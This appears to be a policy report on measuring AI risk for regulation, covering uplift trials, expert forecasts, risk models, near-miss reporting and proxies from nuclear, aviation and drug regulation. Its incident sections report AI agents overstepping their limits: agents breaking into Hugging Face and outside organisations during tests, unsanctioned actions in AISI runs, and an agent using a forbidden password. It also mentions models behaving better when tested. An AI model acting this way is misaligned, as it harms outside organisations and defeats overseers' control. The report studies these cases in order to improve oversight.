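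These trials are quick enough to inform a release decision, which an eight-week laboratory trial usually isn't. But they measure how well people write plans, and the company decides how to run the trials of its own product. In an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessment for a later model, MCNAIR urged the company to expand its trials with human participants and to commission independent assessments.

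### Persuasion and hacking

Persuasion is much easier to study than virology, because a conversation takes minutes and most people can be persuaded of something. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers, mostly from AISI and Oxford, compared AI systems with human persuaders, rather than comparing people who used AI with people who worked without it. Their comparison still measures marginal risk for a campaign that could already hire professionals.

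In one experiment, AI shifted people's opinions on political issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. In another, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, while talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Five to ten months later, the human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a regulator who saw only the first measurement would have overestimated the lasting effect nearly sevenfold.

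AISI also commissioned a trial on hacking from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people, half of them using AI, to carry out three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

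RAND published these results in May 2026. The models it had tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but AISI had already reported in April that Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step simulated attack by itself. A trial that measures how much AI helps people can badly understate the danger from a model that can carry out an attack without them.

### Why trials and test scores disagree

The usual explanation for the laboratory result is that tests measure knowledge, whereas laboratory work also requires practical skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In that study, 57 novices worked on biology problems on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Both this study and the laboratory trial mainly used models from the first half of 2025, so a difference in model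 generation probably doesn't explain much of the gap between their results. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something.

But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials for one of the core tasks. Only 12 of them (21%) completed it, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both workable materials and a workable method in their final attempt, and 41% of those 29 succeeded. Some of the others might have failed anyway, but part of what looked like poor hands-on skill was a planning mistake made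 at a computer.

The hacking trial also suggests hands-on skill is not the whole explanation, since everyone worked on a computer and most uplift estimates were still insignificant. In both trials, people had to complete a long series of steps. When almost everyone fails at some step, a trial that counts only complete successes can miss help with the early steps. RAND found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack.

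Novices are also not very good at using AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas benchmark questions come from experts who use the right technical terms. Someone with training might get more help from the same model. Anthropic considers the help its Sonnet 5 model gives to unskilled attackers limited, but is less certain how much it might speed up skilled ones, which a trial on novices can't determine.

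Safeguards partly explain the hacking result, since half of the people with AI had requests refused. They don't explain why the laboratory trial found less uplift than Zhang and colleagues did, because the laboratory models had no safety classifiers. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, and 89.6% of their participants still reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. As with capability tests, trials without safeguards are a better guide to the danger if safeguards fail.

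The age of the tested models matters most when regulators apply a trial's result to newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and they expect a new trial could find more uplift. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

Better tests could also narrow the gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks that use raw laboratory data, because existing tests may leave out the ambiguity of real experiments. An AI agent can take such a test much faster than a novice can learn laboratory work, but the result still doesn't show what the novice could do.

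### When a null result should lift a rule

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that AI roughly doubles novices' success and a 50% chance that it makes no difference. A trial with 36% power would miss the doubling 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would find no significant difference about 95% of the time. A non-significant result alone should therefore lower the regulator's estimate of the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts are slightly more informative because the AI group did a little worse, and using them lowers the estimate to roughly 25%.

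That is a real change, but a 25% chance of a doubling would be a poor reason to repeal a rule that imposes only a light burden, such as a duty to test. Hong and colleagues' results are more relevant to a burdensome restriction whose supporters claimed that mid-2025 models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The results make that claim hard to defend.

To justify lifting a restriction, a trial should show that any uplift is probably smaller than the amount that would matter. The regulator has to choose that amount beforehand and compare it with the top of the confidence interval. The laboratory trial found no significant effect, but its interval ended at 2.62, so it would pass if the limit were a tripling and fail if it were a doubling. A trial should also use current models without safeguards and include people as skilled as the attackers the rule is meant to stop. Even a good null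 result is weak evidence about next year's models, so the regulator would need to repeat the trial or use capability tests to check whether the newer models are much stronger.

### When a positive result is enough

A positive result is usually enough to justify more testing or stronger safeguards, even if the trial is small and measures only written plans. Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 was weak evidence that novices could build a weapon, but the company could still release the model under the safeguards the trial supported. If a larger trial later found no uplift, Anthropic could relax the safeguards.

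A positive trial is not enough to justify a ban on release. Doubling a success rate of 1% adds one success per 100 attempts, while doubling a rate of 30% adds thirty, so the harm can't be estimated from the ratio alone. A trial also doesn't measure how many people would try, or how many would fail at steps the researchers left out. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Small trials that reach statistical significance also tend to exaggerate the effect.

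Legislators should not make every rule wait for a positive trial, because people need weeks to learn a difficult task and developers may release several new models before the results come out. Capability tests are fast enough to trigger a duty when a model is new. Uplift trials are better for checking, every year or two, whether the scores that trigger the duty still correspond to real help. Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. This evidence would then at least no longer depend on which companies chose to run trials.

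## Expert forecasts and risk models

To turn a measure of uplift into a probability of disaster, researchers also have to estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how many would succeed. They can build a risk model, which splits a route to harm into steps and multiplies the estimates for each step together, or ask experts directly for the probability.

### How a risk model works

The modeller first estimates each step of an attack without AI, then again for attackers who have a particular AI system. In this made-up example, the attackers are criminals who lock a company's files and demand payment.

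| Estimate | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then gaining an administrator's powers | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of then reaching the important machines | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 60% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
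| **Expected damage per year** | **$12 million** | **$81 million** |

The groups make 200 attempts a year without AI, each with a 1.2% chance of success, and 450 with AI, each with a 3.6% chance. None of the estimates behind these figures rises by more than half, but together they raise the expected damage nearly sevenfold.

Errors multiply in the same way. If all seven estimates in a column were 50% too high, the expected damage would be 17 times too high. If each was typically off by a factor of 1.5 but the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out, and the expected damage would typically be off by a factor of about three. The errors are probably related, though, because an expert who overrates AI at one step is likely to overrate it at the next. The estimate would also be ten times too high if the modeller missed a step at which 90% of attackers fail, and too low if the modeller missed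 an easier route.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They estimated the risk without AI from past attacks and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they described the hardest task an AI system could solve on a hacking benchmark and asked how well attackers would do using that system. Unlike an uplift trial, this method also gives estimates for systems that nobody has built yet.

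Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates, then revise them after a discussion. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The estimates implied that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk from seven of the nine kinds of attack, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. However, neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people, so the phishing estimate had little to do with the benchmark results it was supposed to be based on.

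The estimated risk fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which had a long tail of high values. Removing that tail lowers the average even if AI makes no difference, so this may explain part of the fall.

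Only the ransomware model for small companies allows a comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of completing each step were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

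Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They left out safeguards on AI models and any improvement in defences, which probably pushes the estimates up, and entirely new kinds of attack, which pushes them down. But their breakdown shows where the disagreement is. Better data on how many criminals there are and what they cost their victims would probably narrow the ransomware estimate more than another hacking test would.

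### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The best-known figures for biological risks come from asking people to estimate the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

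Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Whether the risk is now 1.5% a year depends on why the forecasts were wrong. If the experts underestimated AI in general, the danger has arrived early. If they overestimated how much a model needs to understand to do well on the test, a high score is less alarming than they assumed. Some weak evidence supports the second explanation. After August 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, put a similar question to 77 other forecasters. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, though o3 had passed the test months earlier and some of them must have known.

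The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. This is lower than their figure for a good score on a written test, which is hard to explain because making a virus seems much more dangerous. With only 46 experts, the difference could be noise.

The experts expected the risk in the influenza scenario to fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if governments required frontier models to stay closed, developers blocked attempts to get around their safeguards, and companies that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders. That would remove nearly nine-tenths of the increase. However, developers already release capable open-weight models, so a regulator could not count on the full reduction.

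Parry and colleagues had also asked their forecasters to predict the 2025 laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The superforecasters' median was 16% and the virologists' was 40%, though the groups were too small to show that one was more accurate. These forecasters overestimated AI in the laboratory, while those in the other study underestimated it on a written test. A regulator therefore can't correct expert forecasts by adjusting them all in the same direction.

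Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is small compared with the spread of the original answers, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second round, but the forecasters had also seen each other's answers by then, so some may have moved towards the group.

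*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a narrower danger, an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. It assumes that AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that a study of the operational side of an attack also finds a significant effect. The yearly probability of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase the paper equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. This implies about two million deaths per epidemic. If an epidemic instead killed 100,000 people, the minimum in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the same increase would mean only 500 expected deaths a year. The estimate therefore depends even more on the assumed size of the epidemic than on the assumed effect of AI.

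### Risk thresholds

To use any of these estimates in a rule, a regulator must also decide how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For risks in between, a common principle requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

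*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using limits on acceptable risk to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would choose the limit, then build a risk model and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Developers would still test for the capability, which is easier to measure than the risk itself.

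Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. By the experts' median forecasts, AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza would add 0.95 points without the safeguards and 0.1 points with them. The regulator would therefore set a capability threshold at or below that level of help and require the safeguards once a model reached the threshold. But if the experts had overestimated the increase threefold, the actual increase without the safeguards would be about 0.3 points, which is below the regulator's limit, and this capability would not need a threshold.

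Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It also lets regulators hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard. Koessler and colleagues admit that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, so that nobody can easily aim for a particular total. This would work less well if the company chose all the assessors.

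Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to establish what level of risk is acceptable for AI. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them until risk estimates improve.

### What experts think of thresholds

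For the white paper *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere asked experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part.

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold (mean 1.56). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and thought companies might play down risks to stay within the limits (1.44).

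The experts disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by training compute, whether a capability threshold should decide if development pauses, and whether open models need separate thresholds. Even on compute, the standard deviation of their answers was only 0.97, compared with 2 if half had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed.

The gap between people in the private sector and everyone else was clearer.

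| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to pick systems for closer scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The private-sector group was probably only about 25 people, but its answers fit what one would expect from those who might have to comply.

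The experts gave mild support (0.56) to using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, the main proposal of Koessler and colleagues. The mean was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. The survey may overstate support for thresholds because it had no question on whether they were a good idea.

### Numbers without past cases

The main objection to all of these figures is that there are few past cases to base them on, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about extinction. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that American nuclear regulators also rely on expert judgement. But nuclear engineers can check parts of their estimates against records of how often pumps and valves fail. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in real attacks.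 The objection is somewhat weaker for cyberattacks than for epidemics, because there are many past attacks from which to estimate the risk without AI. But the records of those attacks are poor, since criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet.

Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already decide what risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, whether or not they state a number. Suppose a company declines to spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that would prevent 90% of the added risk of an epidemic costing $1 trillion. If it is weighing costs against benefits for society, it must think the added risk is below about 0.011% a year. Setting a capability threshold involves a similar judgement, because whoever sets it accepts the risk from every model below it.

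This is a good argument that leaving out the number doesn't avoid the judgement. It doesn't make the number accurate, though for a cheap safeguard that may not matter. The experts' estimate for the influenza scenario, an increase of 0.95 percentage points, is about 86 times the 0.011% at which the safeguard breaks even. Even if the estimate were 50 times too high, the safeguard would still be worth buying, provided attackers could not switch to another company's model.

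Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, so that later estimates can draw on more past cases.

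## Incidents and near misses

Severe accidents at nuclear power plants are too rare for regulators to measure the risk by counting them. American regulators have therefore spent decades studying precursors, which are events that stopped short of a severe accident. A severe accident usually requires several failures at once, and each failure happens by itself far more often. If a backup generator fails to start during a routine test, it would probably have failed in an emergency too, so engineers can learn about part of a possible accident without one happening.

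### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) traces the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) precursor programme to a committee that reviewed the first major study of reactor risk. In 1978 the committee recommended analysing precursors with the methods the study had used for hypothetical accidents. The NRC started the programme in the summer of 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

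Nuclear plant operators must report safety failures and other unusual events to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC analysts take the failures that happened as given and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. If equipment was broken but no emergency occurred, they calculate how much the fault increased the chance of core damage while it lasted. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event normally counts as a precursor if either figure is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

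Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and has two backup generators, each with a 3% chance of failing. If both failed, the crew would have a 5% chance of not restoring power in time. The chance of core damage is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.000045, which makes the event a precursor but not a significant one. If one generator was already out for maintenance, the chance is 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.0015, and the event is significant. These figures are made up, and the first calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. A shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, would make that first probability much higher.

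In 1983, both breakers that should have automatically shut down the Salem 1 reactor failed to open. Operators shut it down by hand about three seconds later. The core was unharmed, but the NRC estimated that the event had a 1 in 200 chance of leading to core damage. The latest significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had a damaged reactor vessel lid and possible faults in its emergency cooling.

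Adding up the scores and dividing by the reactors' total years of operation gives a rough estimate of the accident rate. For 1969 to 1979, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports, found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one about every four years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 0.16 per 1,000, or about one every 60 years for the same fleet. Sattison reports that more reliable systems and extra protections explained the lower risk, but warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's results because the NRC kept changing how it selected and modelled events.

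*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 operator reports in 2024, of which analysts studied 24 closely. Nine were precursors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified a tenth through an inspection finding on a fault for which there was no operator report. There were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others, so a simple count would be a poor measure of how close the industry had come to an accident.

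The programme depends on unusually good reporting. The law requires operators to report events, the NRC keeps permanent inspectors at every plant, and the penalties for hiding an event are severe. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Analysts also have detailed models of how each plant could fail. He thinks a precursor programme needs models mature enough for analysts to be confident that they cover the possible routes to an accident.

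### The accident pyramid

A cruder idea about small failures has been popular since Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a study of industrial accidents in 1931. He claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a pyramid and conclude that reducing minor accidents will also reduce serious ones.

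Critics object that minor and major accidents can have different causes. A refinery might prevent most cuts and falls by buying better gloves and boots, without making an explosion any less likely. Its managers could become less careful about explosions because the injury figures looked good. Heinrich's evidence was also weak, since he relied on reports by supervisors, who generally blamed the workers.

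The NRC's method mostly avoids this problem because it counts only events on a possible path to core damage. A worker breaking a leg at a nuclear plant is an accident, but not a precursor to a meltdown. Similarly, a chatbot inventing a court case is poor evidence about whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. An agent that uses a password it was told to leave alone is a better candidate for a precursor, because the same behaviour with more access could do much more damage.

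### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the details to other airlines.

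The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an incident reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union said the reports could not go to the regulator. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the job in April 1976 and now usually gets more than 10,000 reports a month. People who report within ten days of an incident receive limited immunity from enforcement.

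Voluntary aviation incident reports have helped regulators write rules without knowing how often each mistake happens. For example, they contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. But they are a poor measure of risk, because people choose whether to file them and nobody checks most of the accounts. The FAA generally advises against using them to establish trends, but says they can be very effective for identifying hazards and accident precursors.

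The number of incident reports can rise without any increase in danger. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, air traffic controllers' share of the reports NASA receives each year rose from about 1% to about 10% after a new reporting programme for controllers opened. This was probably because reporting had become easier, not because controllers had become more dangerous.

AI developers have a similar reason to share near misses. Bommasani and colleagues note that a technique for getting round one language model's safeguards often works on many others. If a developer finds and fixes such a weakness in private, its competitors may remain exposed without knowing it, as TWA was.

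### The AI record of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out much of an espionage campaign. The hackers had tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state.

In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test in July. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April.

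AISI has looked systematically for unsanctioned actions, meaning things an agent does without permission, and found them in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%, but this accounts only for sampling error. AISI's permissive conditions gave the agents more room to take such actions than a tightly restricted product would, so the rate in ordinary use could lie well outside the interval.

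The espionage campaign harmed the organisations the hackers broke into, and the failed attempts were precursors. It is harder to say how much of that harm was due to AI, because state-backed hackers broke into organisations long before language models existed. Marginal risk covers only the break-ins that would not have happened without Claude, and nobody knows how many there were.

The intrusion at Hugging Face harmed the company. For a regulator worried about loss of control, it was also a precursor to something worse, because agents that ignored their limits in the same way but had more access could do far greater damage. The same is true of Anthropic's breaches.

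The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can more easily distinguish harm from its precursors because it measures events against a single outcome, damage to the reactor core. It leaves Three Mile Island off its list of precursors because the core there was damaged. An AI regulator would first have to choose an outcome, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital system or an agent that its developer can no longer switch off, and that choice could determine whether an event counted as harm or as a precursor.

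Whether AISI's 10 runs were precursors depends on what the agents did, which the total alone doesn't show. Reading a file outside the task might lead nowhere, but stealing an administrator's password might leave only one or two obstacles to a serious breach.

A risk model could supply the missing scores. In the made-up ransomware model, a criminal group using AI begins each attempt with a 3.6% chance of locking the victim's files. Once the group has administrator privileges, only two steps remain, with success rates of 50% and 60%, so its overall chance rises to 30%. If the victim stopped the attack at that point, an analyst could score the event at 0.3. That score would be only as reliable as the expert judgement behind the model.

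### Whether test scores gave warning

Cyber test scores rose before the intrusions of 2026. The scores of OpenAI's models on one hacking exercise nearly tripled between August and November 2025. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had completed its 32-step simulated attack for the first time. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator who took the April result seriously would have had some time to ask developers how well they isolated their tests from the internet.

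Test results gave less warning of the other incidents. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025, before OpenAI's November result, and the earliest tests that led to breaches by Anthropic's own models took place in the same month as AISI's report. A regulator waiting for a model to complete a full simulated attack would have had no warning of the espionage campaign and little or none of the earliest breaches.

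Even when scores rose before an intrusion, that order is weak evidence that they predict harm. Scores kept rising throughout 2025 and 2026, so an intrusion in almost any month would have followed a rise. Companies were probably also running more agents, giving them more access and watching them more closely, and any of these changes could have led to more reported intrusions. There are too few incidents to separate these explanations.

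A more convincing reason to expect a connection between hacking test scores and real intrusions is that a model has to be able to hack before it can break into anything. A high score shows that the model has this ability, but not how often it will use it against a real company. To measure that, researchers would need to compare intrusions per million runs between strong and weak models running at the same time with similar access.

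The scores were also little help in predicting who the attacker would be. Capability tests mostly measure what a malicious person could do with a model, but in the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers' own agents did the damage during tests. A testing duty that begins only when a model goes on sale could therefore start too late.

A link between test scores and harm in cybersecurity would not show that tests predict harm in other fields. A simulated network closely resembles a real one, and a model can attack either without a person's physical help. A written virology test is much less like laboratory work, which may partly explain why the models' high scores did not translate into success on the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. There has also been no AI-assisted biological disaster to compare the scores with.

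### Why incident counts mislead

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database called the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find news reports of AI incidents and gathers information about how serious they were. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it relies mostly on the press. Journalists can easily report a chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice, but they may never hear about an agent that escaped from a test environment if an engineer stopped it within minutes. The database therefore probably misses many of the precursors that would be most useful to a regulator.

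A complete list of incidents would still be hard to interpret without knowing how much people used AI. If serious incidents rose from three one year to 12 the next while the number of agent runs grew tenfold, the rate per run would have fallen by 60%. The NRC knows how many reactors are running and for how long. No regulator has a similar count for AI agents, let alone one that separates agents with access to sensitive systems from those that only book restaurants.

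Better monitoring raises the number of incidents a developer reports. If a developer went from catching 10% of its agents' unsanctioned actions to catching 40%, its reported total would quadruple even if the agents behaved exactly as before. A developer with no monitoring could report no incidents and look safer than its competitors.

A regulator that punished companies for high incident totals would make those totals less reliable, because companies could lower them by looking less hard for incidents. NASA's paper *ASRS*, written about 25 years after its aviation incident reporting scheme began, warns that fear of legal liability can distort a company's internal investigations. It adds that companies may suppress safety information that makes them look bad or helps a competitor.

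Making reports compulsory does not by itself ensure that people file them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. Nuclear operators comply partly because an inspector on site would probably notice if they didn't.

For these reasons, a rise or fall in the number of reported incidents is a poor reason to impose or lift a restriction. A single serious incident can be much more informative, because it proves that such an event is possible and an investigation can often find which protection failed. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, a regulator could have asked every developer to check how it isolated its hacking tests, even without knowing how often such tests went wrong.

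### What a clean record proves

Developers may argue that a model is safe because it has run many times without an incident. By the rule of three, n runs without an incident give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the true incident rate. The rule assumes that each run has an independent chance p of an incident, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n.

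| Runs without an incident | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 122 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (1 in a million) |

If none of AISI's 122 runs had included an unsanctioned action, the true rate under those conditions could still have been as high as 2.5%. A thousand clean runs would lower that limit to 0.3%, but a company whose agents did a million runs a day could still have up to 3,000 incidents daily.

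The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed every incident. If monitoring catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n. It rises further, by an unknown amount, if models behave better in tests than in real use. Incident-free runs by an old model are weak evidence about a more capable new one.

The same reasoning applies to the absence of an AI catastrophe. None occurred in the roughly four years between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late 2026. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 53% a year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, so four years without a catastrophe are compatible with almost any estimate, and people who think the risk is low need other reasons for thinking so.

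Precursors can narrow the range much further. Suppose a fleet of reactors ran for 1,000 reactor-years without core damage. The rule of three would show only that the accident rate was probably below 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. If the scores of all the precursors in that period added up to 0.2, the estimated rate would be 0.2 per 1,000, 15 times lower than the upper bound. This gain comes from knowing how often the remaining protections fail. AI developers could start to collect that information by recording what kept each near miss from causing harm and testing how reliably that protection works.

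## Substitute measures in drugs, cars and banks

AI regulators have had only a few years to learn whether their measurements track harm. Regulators of medicines, cars and banks have relied on proxies for decades, and some of those proxies failed badly. They failed for different reasons, so the failures help show what a proxy needs before regulators can base a rule on it.

### Heart drugs and the CAST trial

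The most important outcome in a drug trial is often survival, which can take years to measure. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, which is a laboratory value or other early sign that stands in for the real outcome. For example, they may take a shrinking tumour as a sign that a cancer patient will live longer.

In the 1980s, doctors treating people recovering from heart attacks relied on extra heartbeats as a surrogate endpoint for sudden death. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, so many doctors inferred that the drugs would save lives.

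The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats reduce deaths after a heart attack. Researchers gave one of three drugs to 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. They then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats went away to continue with the drug or take a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already done well on the surrogate endpoint. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that within about ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

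The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), could not explain the extra deaths. It also found no difference between the groups in fainting, chest pain or repeat heart attacks, so a doctor watching for milder problems would have had little warning of the deaths.

Extra beats did predict death, but the mistake was to assume that getting rid of them would get rid of the danger. A hospital could sensibly have used them only to decide which patients to watch closely. Similarly, a regulatory trigger that only selects models for inspection just has to predict danger. But if developers can escape a duty by lowering the measurement, lowering it also has to make the model safer.

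A result about a surrogate endpoint may also apply only to the patients who took part. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended CAST's findings to heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Approving first and confirming later

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still approves some drugs on surrogate endpoints, because people with a fatal illness may die before a survival trial ends. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness if the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

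The FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. Of the 111 granted before 2012, it had converted 88 to full approval. Five were still waiting for a trial or for the FDA's review, which implies about 18 had been withdrawn. Two of the five dated from 2001 or earlier, so they had gone about 20 years without confirmation.

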